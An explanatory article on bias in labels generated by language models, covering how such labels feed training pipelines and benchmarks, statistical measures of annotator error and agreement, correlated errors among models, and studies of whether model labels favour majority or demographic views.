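# Bias in model-generated labels used to train and evaluate later AI systems

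## What are model-generated labels, and what would make them biased?

A label is a category, score or preference attached to an item of data. A comment might have the label "hateful" or "not hateful", a web page a quality score from 0 to 5, and a pair of answers a note of which is better. Machine-learning systems learn from labelled examples, and developers test them on others. Until recently, people supplied most of these labels, either as trained annotators following a written guide or as crowd-workers, who do small paid tasks through platforms such as Amazon Mechanical Turk. A model-generated label comes instead from a language model, a system trained on very large amounts of text to predict what comes next. A language model that labels data is called a model annotator.

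The use of model-generated labels dates largely from 2023, when *ChatGPT Outperforms Crowd-Workers for Text-Annotation Tasks* (Gilardi, Alizadeh and Kubli, 2023) found that GPT-3.5 matched the labels of trained research assistants about 25 percentage points more often than crowd-workers did, at roughly a thirtieth of the price. *Large Language Model Hacking* (Baumann, Röttger and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 93 papers on labelling for social science. Of these, 85 recommended model annotators, at least under some conditions, but 48 of the 85 did not address validating the labels. The team repeated 37 published labelling tasks with 18 models, collected 13 million labels and used them to test 2,361 hypotheses. The labels led to a wrong conclusion for about 31% of the hypotheses with the strongest models tested, and for about half with the smaller ones. Missing a real effect was more common than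 finding a false one. The risk depended heavily on the task, ranging from 5% for detecting humour to over 65% for classifying ideology under some settings.

### Where the labels go

Many model-generated labels are used to train a second, smaller model, known as the student, because labelling a whole dataset with a large model is expensive. *LittleLearner* (2026) estimates that labelling all of FineWeb-Edu, a public collection of educational web text, with Google's Gemini Flash would cost about $46 million. A developer therefore has the large model label a sample, trains a small classifier on that sample, and runs the classifier over the rest. *Large Language Models in the Abuse Detection Pipeline* (Kath, Badhe and colleagues, 2026) describes a case from news analysis in which three language models voted on whether texts showed media bias. This produced 48,330 labels, about ten times as many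 as existing human-labelled sets held, which were then used to train small classifiers.

Developers now use the same method to sort the raw text that new language models learn from. For *Essential-Web v1.0* (2025), Essential AI collected labels from Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, an open model with 32 billion parameters, and used them to train a student model with half a billion parameters. The student then labelled 23.6 billion web documents by topic, page type, complexity and quality. Anyone building a training set can filter on those labels, so a page's quality label can determine whether a future model is trained on it.

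Other labels record a choice between responses. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, explains in *Claude's new constitution* that Claude ranks possible responses and that these rankings can help train later versions. Developers also use language models as judges, to grade or compare the outputs of other models, and to help build benchmarks, the fixed test sets used to compare models. Fang, Garcia Bernardo and van Kesteren (2026), in *A Methodological Guide on Using Large Language Models for Reproducible Text Annotation*, list one way to do this, in which a strong model drafts the reference labels and people verify them. Any bias they miss becomes part of the answer key and no longer looks like an error.

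### One comment through the pipeline

Whether a comment is labelled toxic depends on the definition of toxicity. *The Hidden Assumptions Behind AI Labels* (Casanova, Kocielnik and Alvarez, 2026) gives the example of a player in an online game who types "you are awful at this". A games company may label the comment toxic because it counts any disruptive insult, but a researcher studying hate speech would not, because the comment doesn't attack a protected group, such as a religious or ethnic one.

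Suppose the games company wants a filter. It writes its definition into a prompt, adds the comment, and asks for one of two answers, "toxic" or "not toxic". The model turns this text into a list of numbers, h, and computes a probability for every token (a word or piece of a word) that could come next:

P(token i) = exp(wᵢ · h) / Σⱼ exp(wⱼ · h)

The wᵢ are weights that the model learned for token i, and the sum runs over the whole vocabulary. If "toxic" gets 0.7 and "not toxic" gets 0.3, the software, at the usual setting for labelling work, picks the more likely answer and stores "toxic" as a hard label. A soft label would keep both probabilities.

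As Fang and colleagues point out, the model's answer is the most likely continuation of the prompt, which may not be the correct label. Which continuation is most likely depends on both the definition in the prompt and what the model learned in training about how people use the word "toxic". These can conflict, and the model does not always follow the prompt. In *On the Limits of LLM Adaptability* (2026), the same Caltech researchers found that added instructions or examples corrected only about a third of nine models' initial errors.

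A script repeats the step for, say, fifty thousand comments and writes a table of comments and their labels. The student trains on that table. It usually doesn't receive the company's definition directly, so it can learn the definition only from the model annotator's labels.

Labels can also pass through a longer chain of models. For *MoganBert-TR* (2026), a Turkish language model, the developers had a language model score about 6,000 documents from 0 to 5. A mid-sized classifier trained on those scores reproduced 70.7% of them exactly. That classifier was too slow for the full collection, so the developers trained a faster one on about 480,000 of its decisions to keep or discard a text. The faster classifier agreed with the slower one on 94.4% of new documents and ran about ninety times as fast. Because the 94.4% measures only agreement between the two classifiers, it would be just as high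 if the slower one consistently discarded good text of some particular kind.

### How a model annotator is made

Bias in the labels could enter at any of several stages of the model's training. Pretraining on text produces a base model, which continues whatever passage it receives and will label a comment only if a label is a plausible continuation. Instruction tuning, often called supervised fine-tuning, then trains it on pairs of requests and good responses so that it does what a user asks. Preference training uses pairs of responses in which one is marked as better. One common method, direct preference optimization, adjusts the model directly from those pairs, as *OLMo-Detect* (2026) explains, whereas reinforcement learning from human feedback first trains a separate reward model to predict which response people would prefer. In reinforcement learning, the model produces responses, receives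 a score for each, and changes so that high-scoring responses become more likely. The score can come from a reward model or, with "verifiable rewards", from a fixed rule, such as one that checks a sum. *The Hidden Cost of Thinking* (2026) reports that the instruction-following version of Olmo 3, an openly documented model, went through pretraining, supervised fine-tuning, direct preference optimization and verifiable rewards, in that order. The stages after pretraining are together called post-training. To find out whether instruction tuning causes a bias, researchers therefore need to compare a base model with its own tuned version, and ideally to test the model after each stage in between.

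### Four meanings of "majority"

Casanova and colleagues warn that a model's understanding of a concept may skew toward "the majority interpretation". Similar complaints are common, and "majority" has at least four different meanings across them.

Labels can be biased toward the majority class, the label that most items carry. In one collection of 24,783 tweets that Casanova and colleagues used, 5.8% counted as hateful. An annotator that always answered "not hateful" would be right on 94.2% of the tweets but would find no hate speech. In their set of gaming chat, where 42.5% of messages were toxic, always answering "not toxic" would be right 57.5% of the time.

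It can mean the majority vote of the people who judged an item. In MD-Agreement, a dataset of English social media posts, five annotators judge each post. If three call a post offensive and two do not, the majority label is "offensive", the same as if all five had agreed. Cui, Huang and Adel (2025), in *Bias in, Bias out*, note that such voting can suppress minority perspectives, especially when the annotators are similar to one another.

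Bias also has a common social meaning, which is favoring the view of the largest or most powerful group. Cui and colleagues note that annotators who do not know African-American Vernacular English often mark supportive phrases in the dialect as hateful. These annotators read the phrases as speakers of the English treated as standard would. The most powerful group is not always the largest. English makes up nearly half of all indexed web content, although most of the world's people do not speak it.

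Last, the dominant reading of a concept is the most common understanding of it. A model follows this reading instead of the task's definition if, for example, the task defines toxicity as an attack on a protected group but the model marks "you are awful at this" as toxic because people commonly call any nasty remark toxic. People from every social group may share the dominant reading.

Evidence for one of these biases is not evidence for the others, and a single label can fit one while going against another. When a model flags a friendly phrase in African-American English as hateful, the label departs from the majority class, since most comments are not hateful, but it favors the socially dominant group. A model that clears nearly every comment leans toward the majority class, but its label counts alone don't show whose opinions its labels match. If a panel is drawn entirely from one minority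 community, its majority vote expresses a minority's view.

### Random and systematic error

An annotator can be wrong without being biased. For example, two annotators might each label 800 of a thousand comments correctly on a first pass.

If an annotator labels 1,000 comments as hateful or not hateful, and has an independent 20% chance of being wrong each time it labels a comment, its errors are random. Keeping the most common of five answers for each comment reduces the expected number of errors from 200 to about 58, and keeping the most common of fifteen reduces it to about 4. A second annotator never recognises sarcasm, so it always labels the collection's 200 sarcastic hateful comments "not hateful". Keeping the most common of fifteen answers still leaves all 200 errors. Labels are biased when they contain systematic errors like these.

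Most real annotators mix the two, and several annotators may share their mistakes. For numerical scores, the expected squared error of an average over n annotators is

b² + γV + (1 − γ)V/n

where b is the lean they have in common, V is the variance of one annotator's score around that lean, and γ is the correlation between annotators. Only the last term shrinks as n grows. *From Fallback to Frontline* (2026) applies this reasoning to people: annotators from one cultural milieu share norms and media habits, so some error remains however many of them a researcher recruits. Models have the same trouble. *JABER* (2026) cites findings of substantial error correlations among model judges, which means that ten judgments may hold much less than ten judgments' worth of evidence. The three-model vote on media bias, likewise, could cancel only those errors that at least two of the models did not share.

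High label accuracy gives little protection against biased results. Yang and Wang (2026), in *Benchmark Illusion*, simulated 10,000 patient records in which a drug raised the chance of a side effect, with a true effect of 1.0 on the scale of their statistical model. An annotator that flipped 15% of labels at random produced an estimate of 0.62. The random errors biased the estimate because each record had only one label, so they could not be averaged out, and adding records would not have helped. A second annotator, 93.6% accurate, missed a quarter of the real side effects among treated patients but only 1% among the others, and its labels produced an estimate of 0.37. A third, 93.8% accurate, mostly missed side effects in the untreated group, and its labels produced an estimate of 1.43. Both annotators were more accurate than the random one, but their estimates were further from the true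 effect.

Yang and Wang also had eight language models, including Gemma-3-27B and Olmo-3-7B, re-score children's essays from a trial of a literacy programme. The programme's estimated effect was 0.44 with the human graders' scores and between 0.19 and 0.35 with the models' scores. All eight models could have produced lower estimates because of a shared bias or because their scoring was noisier. The human graders may also have been too generous to the pupils in the programme.

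### The human yardstick

Human labels also have biases, which Cui and colleagues sort into three kinds by origin. Instruction bias comes from the design of the task. For example, "Is this inappropriate?" and "Is this morally wrong?" can draw different answers about the same text. Annotator bias comes from the beliefs, habits and background of the person labelling. Contextual and cultural bias arises when a task assumes one society's norms. Cui and colleagues cite a study of a gesture that signalled patience in Egypt, something positive in Greece and confrontation in Italy. They also cite hate-speech classifiers trained on American data. When these were run on translated data from languages such as Korean and Arabic, their scores fell by up to 42% and they missed four times as many hateful items.

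The three kinds of bias overlap in practice, and the scheme applies fairly well to model annotators. Instruction bias applies directly, because a prompt replaces the annotation guide, and that prompt is often short and has never been piloted. The model's training replaces the person's background. Cultural bias may be harder to notice in models, since the same model can label data for every country.

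Researchers who check a model against human reference labels are therefore comparing two imperfect sources. Disagreement does not show which source is wrong, and Fang and colleagues caution that even carefully made reference labels may contain errors. Agreement can also mislead, because a model that repeats the humans' errors will agree with them. *AltRA-Test* (2026), which proposes a test for whether a model can replace human annotators, acknowledges that every test of this type has this limit.

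One partial remedy is to measure how well people do the same task. *Enhancing LLM-Based Data Annotation with Error Decomposition* (2026) gives the model's instructions to two human annotators who did not help make the reference labels. It uses their systematic errors to estimate how much of the model's error comes from ambiguity in the task. The method assumes that ambiguity misleads people and models in the same way, and it still treats the original reference labels as correct.

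## How can the bias of a model annotator be measured?

Researchers usually measure bias by running the model annotator on a sample of items that people have already labelled and comparing the two sets of labels. The simplest score is accuracy, the share of items on which the labels match. Accuracy counts every mistake equally, whichever way it shifts the results, so it does not show the direction of the bias.

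### Error rates in each class

For a yes-or-no label, two rates describe an annotator's errors. The true positive rate is the share of positive items that the annotator labels positive, and the false positive rate is the share of negative items that it wrongly labels positive. If a fraction p of all items is truly positive, the fraction q that the annotator labels positive is

q = p × (true positive rate) + (1 − p) × (false positive rate)

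Suppose 9.2% of 10,000 comments are hateful, and an annotator has a true positive rate of 20% and a false positive rate of 1%. It flags 184 of the 920 hateful comments and about 91 of the other 9,080. The measured rate of hate is about 2.7%, less than a third of the true rate. The annotator misses four-fifths of the hateful comments, yet its accuracy is about 92%, because most comments are not hateful and it labels nearly all of those correctly.

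The measured rate can also be correct when the labels are poor. If the same annotator had a false positive rate of 8.1%, it would wrongly flag about 736 harmless comments, which is also the number of hateful comments it misses. These errors would cancel out, and the measured rate would match the true rate of 9.2%. A researcher who compared only the totals would not notice the errors.

Researchers can use the two rates to test for different kinds of bias if they compute them on the right items. If both rates are low on a rare class, this suggests a lean toward the majority class. A higher false positive rate on comments in African-American English than on other comments suggests a lean toward the socially dominant group. To test for a lean toward the dominant reading, researchers need items whose label under the task's definition differs from their label under the common understanding, and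 a random sample may contain few of them.

Anyone who knows both error rates can run the formula backwards to recover the true rate:

p = (q − false positive rate) / (true positive rate − false positive rate)

The result is sensitive to small mistakes, though. In the example above, a researcher who put the false positive rate at 2% instead of 1% would estimate that 4.2% of comments were hateful. At 0.5%, the estimate would be 11.5%. The true positive rate is hard to measure for rare labels. A random sample of 500 comments would contain only about 46 hateful ones, so the estimated rate would have a standard error of about six percentage points. Prediction-powered inference, explained in the section on correction, is one way to combine a small human-labelled sample with many model labels.

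*Partial Identification from LLM Prompts* (Chen, Rambachan and Tamer, 2026) derives the range of possible true rates when researchers know only limits on the error rates. If the true positive rate is at least a and the false positive rate is at most 1 − b, the true rate lies between (q + b − 1)/b and q/a, with the range cut off at 0 and 1. For the hateful comments, a true positive rate of at least 20% and a false positive rate of at most 1% put the true rate between 1.8% and 13.7%. With no limits on the error rates, the true rate could be anything from 0% to 100%, because the labels might be unrelated to the truth.

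### Agreement beyond chance

Researchers often report how much a model agrees with a person or with another model. Raw agreement is misleading when one label is rare. Suppose two models each answer "yes" to a random 2% of items. They will agree on about 96% of items because both answer "no" to most of them, even though their labels contain no information.

Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

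Chance agreement is the agreement the two annotators would reach if each assigned labels at random but at its usual rates. For the two models above, observed and chance agreement are both 96%, so kappa is zero. Perfect agreement gives a kappa of 1. For scores on a scale, weighted kappa penalises large differences more than small ones.

Kappa can also fall when a label is rare, even if the annotators are just as accurate. Suppose two annotators each catch 90% of hateful comments and wrongly flag 5% of the rest, with independent errors. If half the comments are hateful, their kappa is 0.72. If 2% are hateful, it is 0.23. A low kappa on a rare label may therefore reflect the label's rarity, and researchers can't directly compare kappas from datasets with different proportions of hateful comments.

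Kappa also does not measure correctness, since annotators that make the same systematic error will agree. Agreement can be high mainly because annotators default to the same label, as happened with a Bengali dataset discussed later.

### Items on which people disagree

The measures described above assume that each item has one correct label. People often disagree about how to label jokes, insults and political remarks, and a researcher may want to know whether the model's answers are distributed in the same way as human answers. This requires several human labels for each item and a distribution of answers from the model.

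A researcher can get the model's distribution over labels in at least three ways: read the probabilities that the model assigns to each label, ask the same question many times and count the answers, or ask the model to state its confidence. These methods can give different results. *Aligning LLM Uncertainty with Human Disagreement in Subjectivity Analysis* (Lu, Ji and colleagues, 2026) uses stated confidence. The model gives a label and a number above 0.5 and up to 1, so "offensive, 0.8" becomes 80% offensive and 20% not offensive. The paper compares this split with the annotators' split. In its offensive-language data, an average of 83% of a post's annotators chose the majority label.

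The comparison that Lu and colleagues use is total variation distance, half the sum of the absolute differences between the two distributions:

TV(P, Q) = ½ Σ |P(label) − Q(label)|

Total variation distance is the smallest share of answers that would have to change for the human and model label distributions to match. A second measure, Kullback–Leibler divergence, is Σ P(label) × log[P(label)/Q(label)], where P is the human distribution and Q is the model's. It is large when the model gives a common human answer almost no probability, and infinite when the model gives that answer zero probability.

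The entropy gap compares only how spread out the answers are. Entropy is −Σ P(label) × log P(label). For two labels, with logarithms to base 2, it runs from 0 bits when all answers are the same to 1 bit for an even split. The gap is the model's entropy minus the people's, so a negative number means the model's answers vary less than the people's.

The table applies these measures to a joke that 60% of people call offensive.

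| Model's answers (offensive / not) | Total variation distance | Kullback–Leibler divergence (bits) | Entropy gap (bits) | Top answer matches the majority vote |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% / 40% | 0 | 0 | 0 | Yes |
| 95% / 5% | 0.35 | 0.80 | −0.68 | Yes |
| 40% / 60% | 0.20 | 0.12 | 0 | No |
| 5% / 95% | 0.55 | 1.65 | −0.68 | No |

No single column is enough to tell whether a model leans toward the majority, so researchers need to check both the spread of its answers and their direction. The entropy gap is the same for a model that exaggerates the majority's view and one that exaggerates the minority's. It is zero for the model that answers 40/60, even though that model has the two sides reversed.

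A score against the majority vote can't reveal such a lean, as the last column shows. The model that matches the people exactly and the one that nearly erases the minority both get full marks. The problem gets worse when researchers sample only one answer per item from the model. On a hundred such jokes, a model that always gave the majority's answer would score 100%. A model that reproduced the human split would score about 60%, as would a person picked at random for each joke. Researchers who picked the most accurate model would therefore pick the one with the strongest lean toward the majority.

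Distribution measures require more human labels per item than most datasets have. If 60% of a population would call a joke offensive, a panel of five people from that population will be unanimous about 9% of the time. A model that answered exactly 60/40 would have an average total variation distance of 0.17 from such panels, only because the panels are small. Small panels also make people look more unanimous on average than they are, which can partly hide how much less a model's answers vary than people's.

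### Estimating error rates without reference labels

Human labels cost money, so researchers would like to estimate a model's error rates from model labels alone. The usual method, which the statisticians Philip Dawid and Allan Skene published in 1979, estimates the errors of several observers when nobody knows the right answers. *Variance-Aware LLM Annotation for Strategy Research* (2026) recommends using it with language models as the observers when the models agree poorly or a researcher suspects that one of them has a systematic bias.

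The Dawid–Skene model gives every item a hidden true label and every annotator a confusion matrix, a table of how often the annotator gives each label to items of each true class. For yes-or-no labels, this table contains just the true and false positive rates and their complements. The procedure starts from a rough guess, such as the majority vote, and then alternates between two steps:

1. For each item, compute the probability of each possible true label k. This is proportional to how common k is, multiplied by each annotator's probability of giving the label it gave if k were true.
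2. Treat those probabilities as partial labels, and use them to re-estimate how common each class is and how often each annotator makes each error.

The steps repeat until the numbers stop changing. An annotator that often disagrees with the emerging consensus gets less weight. If an annotator keeps making the same mistake, such as calling neutral texts negative, the method can discount that mistake.

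Two annotators are too few to estimate error rates from yes-or-no labels without more information. Their labels provide three independent frequencies, but the statistical model has five unknowns: the true rate of "yes" and two error rates for each annotator. *Empirical Study on the Characteristics and Evolution of AI-usage in GitHub Repositories* (2026) applied the method to two language models labelling code comments. It started the estimates from 400 human labels and assumed that the models were usually right. Three annotators provide seven independent frequencies, and there are only seven unknowns if the annotators' errors are independent once the true label is known.

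The first step multiplies the annotators' probabilities together, which assumes that their errors are independent. This assumption often fails for language models. Suppose that 20% of comments are toxic and that three models each have a true positive rate of 80% and a false positive rate of 10%. Two label a comment "toxic" and the third labels it "not toxic". If their errors are independent, the probability that the comment is toxic is 78%. If the first two models are near-copies that always give the same answer, their labels count as only one vote, and the probability falls to 31%, so the comment is probably not toxic.

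The error also affects the estimated reliabilities. Because the two copies always agree, the procedure can rate them as accurate and the third model as poor. *Where Is the Truth When AI Agents Disagree?* (2026) describes how a group of systems that share a base model, prompt or document collection can create a false majority in this way. It proposes reducing each member's weight so that the whole group counts as about one vote.

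Balasubramanian, Podkopaev and Kasiviswanathan (2026), in *Dependence-Aware Label Aggregation for LLM-as-a-Judge via Ising Models*, estimate the dependence between judges instead of assuming which models belong together. For each pair of judges, they add a term for how much more often the two vote alike than their separate tendencies would produce. They tested six models, including Claude Sonnet 4.5, gpt-oss-120b and DeepSeek-R1. On toxic comments, their method was 79% accurate, compared with 72% for a weighted vote that assumed independence and 69% for a simple majority vote. It was more accurate than the weighted vote at judging whether passages answered questions (90% against 82%) and whether summaries were accurate (68% against 61%). They also prove that a method that assumes independence can keep getting a fixed share of items wrong however many judges vote, even if every judge is better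 than chance.

The toxicity result depends on human labels set by majority vote, where a comment counted as toxic if at least half of its annotators marked it so. The gain therefore shows that the method recovers the majority's label better, but it doesn't measure how well the method represents the annotators who disagreed.

Chen and colleagues are more cautious because language models share training text, benchmarks and synthetic data, so their errors may depend on one another in any way. Without independence, the Dawid–Skene estimates are not justified. They instead use error limits measured against outside labels and keep track of which model gave which answer. Two "yes" votes from reliable models are better evidence than two from unreliable ones, a difference that is lost in a simple vote count. In an example with three models labelling toxicity, using separate error limits for each model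 roughly halved the width of the range for the true rate.

### How often models make the same mistakes

How much this matters depends on how often real models make the same errors. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) measured this using published answers from two leaderboards. The first set covers 349 models and 12,032 multiple-choice questions on a leaderboard run by Hugging Face, a platform for sharing open models. The second covers 71 models and 14,042 questions on Stanford's Helm leaderboard. Two accurate models will often agree because both are right, so the team looked only at questions that both models in a pair got wrong and counted how often the two models chose the same wrong answer.

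When both models in a pair answered a Helm question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average, compared with 33% if they had picked randomly among the wrong options. On the Hugging Face questions, most of which had ten options, the figures were 42% and 13%. Models from the same company or with the same underlying architecture shared more errors. However, on the Hugging Face data, pairs of average accuracy that shared neither company nor architecture still chose the same wrong answer on about 40% of the questions both got wrong. Grouping models by company or architecture would therefore miss much of the dependence between their errors. More accurate models also shared more errors, so there is less reason to expect a panel of stronger models to correct its members' mistakes.

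Random choice is a low baseline for agreement, because some wrong answers are more plausible than others, and people would also converge on those. Mistakes in the answer key also raise the measured rate of shared errors, because two models that both give the correct answer are then counted as sharing an error. This could explain some of the increase among accurate models, which make fewer real errors, so mistakes in the key account for a larger share of their apparent ones.

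Kim and colleagues also ran a test closer to ordinary labelling, in which 20 models rated how well résumés fitted job descriptions. The researchers rated 450 of the résumé-job pairs by hand, calculated how each model's ratings differed from their own, and correlated these differences between models. The correlation was about 0.65 for models of average accuracy from different companies. Some of that correlation may come from the human ratings, since an unusual one makes every model appear to err in the same direction. The section on evaluation covers how such similarity affects models' judgments of other models.

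*Sources of Disagreement in Data for LLM Instruction Tuning* (Dsouza and Kovatchev, CoMeDi workshop, 2025) compares agreement among models with agreement among people. Thirty-three computer science students judged 720 conversations, each with two possible replies, and two students judged each conversation. The students' weighted kappa was 0.48 when they rated replies one at a time and 0.43 when they chose between two replies and judged how much better one was. Most pairs of models had a kappa above 0.8, and the lowest was 0.75.

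The difference is large, but the two groups were not doing quite the same task. The researchers gave the students a loose definition of quality to encourage different interpretations. In this part of the study, they did not ask the models for an opinion but treated the reply that was more predictable to each model as its preference. They then rescaled the results so that every model used "no preference" for a fifth of the items. The same wording may be predictable to different models even if they would judge quality differently, and giving every model the same rate of "no preference" labels removes one source of disagreement. Several of the model pairs were also base and instruction-tuned versions of the same model, and no model had more than eight billion parameters.

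The models also disagreed about different replies than the students did. The correlation between the models' disagreement and the students' was only about 0.1 across replies. A researcher who sent human reviewers only the replies these models disagreed about would therefore have missed most of the replies that divided people.

### The alternative annotator test

Calderon, Reichart and Dror (2025), in *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge*, ask whether a model is at least as good a substitute as another human annotator would be. Their test needs at least three people and usually between 50 and 100 items that they have all labelled. For categories, it works as follows:

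1. Leave out one person. For each item, find the share of the remaining people whose label matches the model's, and the share whose label matches that of the person left out.
2. Find the share of items on which the model does at least as well as the person, and the share on which the person does at least as well as the model. Ties count for both.
3. Subtract an allowance from the person's share, because model labels are cheaper, and use a statistical test to check whether the model's share is still larger. The suggested allowance is 0.2 for experts, 0.15 for trained annotators and 0.1 for crowd-workers.
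4. Repeat this for every person, with a correction for running several tests. The model passes if it beats at least half of them.

Calderon and colleagues tested six models, including GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro, on ten datasets. On nine of the datasets, at least one model passed with some form of prompting. None passed on MT-Bench, where experts choose the better of two conversations. The results depended heavily on the allowance, with almost every model passing when it was above 0.3 and almost every model failing when it was below 0.05.

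The test favours the majority by design. Suppose three people label a post "offensive", "offensive" and "not offensive", and the model labels it "offensive". When the test leaves out the third person, the model matches both of the others and the third person matches neither, so the model scores higher. When it leaves out either of the first two, the model ties with that person because they gave the same label. A model that always gives the majority vote can therefore never score lower than any of the annotators, and Calderon and colleagues prove that it gets the highest possible score. They acknowledge that this is a problem for hate speech, where the one person who flags a comment may belong to the group it insults, and suggest giving such items or annotators more weight.

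Ties also let a model pass by giving the most common label every time. In a set of news summaries rated for factual consistency, 89% had a majority score of 5 out of 5. Mistral-7B, which gave mostly 5s, did far better on the test than the other models, although its scores across all the summary ratings correlated only 0.12 with the human scores. Calderon and colleagues correct for this by weighting each item by the inverse of how common its majority label is, so that the rare low scores count as much in total as the 5s.

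A successor, *AltRA-Test*, does not require the same people to label every item. It repeatedly draws three human labels per item, replaces one with the model's, and checks that disagreement on the panel does not rise by more than about 10%. With newer models, including Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.6, 71 of 201 combinations of model and dataset passed, or 95 with the best prompt for each. In 49 of the 71, the model's label increased agreement on the panel. This could mean the model was more reliable than a typical annotator, but a model that suppressed minority answers would have the same effect. A stricter version of the test also fails any model that raises agreement by more than the margin, but the developers tried it only in simulations.

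The test's developers ran it separately for different groups of people, using conversations that annotators had rated for safety. Four models passed against the whole pool of annotators, but only Gemma-3-12B passed in each of 13 groups defined by age, education, gender and race. Gemini 3.1 Pro and two versions of GPT-5.6 all failed among Latinx annotators. All three were tested against the same annotators, so anything unusual about that sample would have affected all three results. Still, the results for the whole pool had shown no sign of a problem.

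## Do model labels side with the majority of people?

A model annotator could favour one social group by agreeing with that group's labels more often than with another's. It could also give the most common answer so consistently that less common answers disappear from the data, regardless of who gave them. A model can do either without the other, so each needs its own test.

### Agreement with different groups

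The early results conflicted. *NLPositionality* (Santy, Liang and colleagues, 2023) found that GPT-4's hate-speech labels agreed more closely with Asian American annotators than with white ones, according to the review of such studies in *Robustness and Confounders in the Demographic Alignment of LLMs with Human Perceptions* (Alipour, Sen and colleagues, 2024). Two other teams used a different dataset, POPQUORN, and both found closer agreement with white annotators, but only one found closer agreement with women.

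*Evaluating how LLM annotations represent diverse views on contentious topics* (Brown, Atreja and colleagues, 2025) used four datasets, including both of these collections. People had labelled social media posts, Wikipedia comments and emails for toxicity, offensiveness or politeness, and had stated their gender, education and, in three datasets, race. GPT-4o mini, Llama 3.3 70B and Gemini 1.5 Flash then labelled the same items with three prompts each, producing 75,223 labels. The team compared each model label with each person's label for that item. They used logistic regression to estimate how the odds of a match changed with the person's traits, the prompt and how much people disagreed about the item.

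The models did not consistently agree more with any one group. They agreed more with white annotators on offensiveness and politeness, but more with non-white annotators on the NLPositionality posts. They agreed more with men on the Wikipedia comments, but less with men on the NLPositionality posts. The differences were also small. Brown and colleagues express them as probabilities between 0.46 and 0.55, where 0.5 appears to mean no difference. If so, the largest difference means the odds of a model matching an annotator's label were about 22% higher for one group than for the other. For example, a model that matched one group's labels 60% of the time would match the other's about 65% of the time.

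Brown and colleagues conclude that under-representing particular groups is not "a substantial concern". They are more cautious when discussing limitations, and acknowledge that four datasets with mixed results cannot provide clear evidence about bias.

They may also have missed some differences because they gave each trait only two values, so Asian, Black and Hispanic annotators all counted as non-white. Alipour and colleagues kept these groups separate when they compared labels from GPT-4o mini and Gemini 1.5 Flash with 219,359 human labels from five datasets. On the NLPositionality posts, the correlation between GPT-4o mini's labels and annotators' average ratings was 0.66 for white annotators, 0.65 for Asian annotators, 0.59 for Hispanic annotators and 0.41 for Black annotators. Asian annotators make up 21% of that dataset and Black annotators 7%, so a single non-white average would hide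 most of the gap. However, the two papers may not have analysed the same people, since one reports that 62% of the dataset's annotators were white and the other reports 28%.

In all five datasets, both models' labels correlated less with Black annotators' ratings than with white annotators' ratings. No other difference between groups held across all five. For GPT-4o mini, the gap ranged from 0.05 to 0.25. Some of the gap is probably noise, because Black annotators are the smaller group in every dataset. Their average rating of a post usually comes from fewer people and is less reliable, which lowers its correlation with any other set of labels.

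Alipour and colleagues avoided this problem in a second analysis by comparing the models with individual annotators. They adjusted for how difficult each item was, how readily each person took offence and how much members of a group agreed with one another. The odds that a model's label matched an annotator's were then about 11% lower for Black annotators and 12% lower for Asian annotators than for white annotators. At a match rate of 60%, that is a difference of about three percentage points, no larger than the differences Brown and colleagues found.

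A small average gap can still matter if it comes from a few items. If the whole three-point gap came from one post in ten, such as posts in African-American English, the gap on those posts would be about 30 points. The gap could be similarly concentrated in posts that target particular groups, but Alipour and colleagues did not account for whom a post targets.

Lai, Urbinati and colleagues (2026), in *The Ghost Annotator*, divided annotators more finely, by age, gender and region together. In most of their comparisons, four models with one to eight billion parameters were least similar to men aged 18 to 30 from sub-Saharan Africa. This evidence is weak because all the annotators came from one dataset, and about 22% of these men were in the quarter of annotators most similar to the models, close to the 25% expected by chance. The pattern also became inconsistent when the team built the models'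 profiles from that same dataset. Newer and larger models can still have trouble with particular groups. For example, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.6 failed the AltRA-Test among Latinx annotators.

### What agreement rates leave out

Comparing agreement rates between groups can't show whether the labels reflect disagreement within each group. Suppose 60% of men and 60% of women call a joke offensive. A model that labels it "offensive" matches 60% of each group, so a comparison by gender would show no bias, even though the label doesn't reflect the views of the other 40%. A model that answered "offensive" 60% of the time would match only 52% of each group on average (0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.4), so it would look worse.

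In Brown and colleagues' clearest result, how much people disagreed about an item predicted whether a model matched a given person far better than any demographic trait did. The same arithmetic explains much of this. A single label can match at most 60% of people on an item that splits them 60 to 40, but it can match everyone on a unanimous item. Brown and colleagues acknowledge this, but they also take the result as a sign that the same items are hard for models and people.

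Disagreement between models is better evidence for that claim. In *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation*, Nakamura, Tan and Yean (2026) had 13 models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.6, classify 1,400 political texts that the three researchers also classified. The models disagreed with one another about three times as much on texts that split the researchers as on texts the researchers agreed on. Even on the texts that split the researchers, the models' average disagreement was only about what would result if two of the 13 models dissented.

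Labeling a text with several models can preserve some sign that people would disagree about it. *Understanding Annotator Safety Policy with Interpretability* (2026) found that pairs of model annotators gave conflicting labels to 10–20% of items in a safety dataset. A project that stores only one answer from one model for each item loses this information.

### Predicting how people will split

A more direct test is to ask a model how people would split on a label. Ni, Fan and colleagues (2025), in *Can Reasoning Help Large Language Models Capture Human Annotator Disagreement?*, gave models the original annotation guidelines and asked what share of annotators would apply a label. They used one dataset on hate speech, three on positive, negative and ambiguous emotions in online comments, and one on preferences between chatbot replies. From each of the five, they drew 1,000 random items and 200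 divisive ones, on which between a third and a half of annotators were in the minority.

They used two main measures. The first is the correlation, across the random items, between the variance of the human labels, p(1 − p), and the predicted variance, p̂(1 − p̂), where p is the share of people who applied a label and p̂ is the model's prediction. It shows how well the model predicts which items divide people but, like the entropy gap, ignores which side the majority took. The second measure, the average of |p − p̂|, takes this into account. For a yes-or-no label, it equals the average total variation distance.

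The team compared three ways of answering in models with 8 to 671 billion parameters. Ordinary instruction-tuned models either answered directly or, when prompted, reasoned step by step first. The third way came from DeepSeek-R1, which learned long reasoning through reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, and from smaller models trained to imitate it.

On the divisive items, these reasoning-trained models beat their ordinary counterparts in only 18% of 50 matched comparisons. On the random items, the results were mixed, and making the models reason for longer rarely helped. But step-by-step reasoning reduced the ordinary models' error on divisive items in 70% of comparisons.

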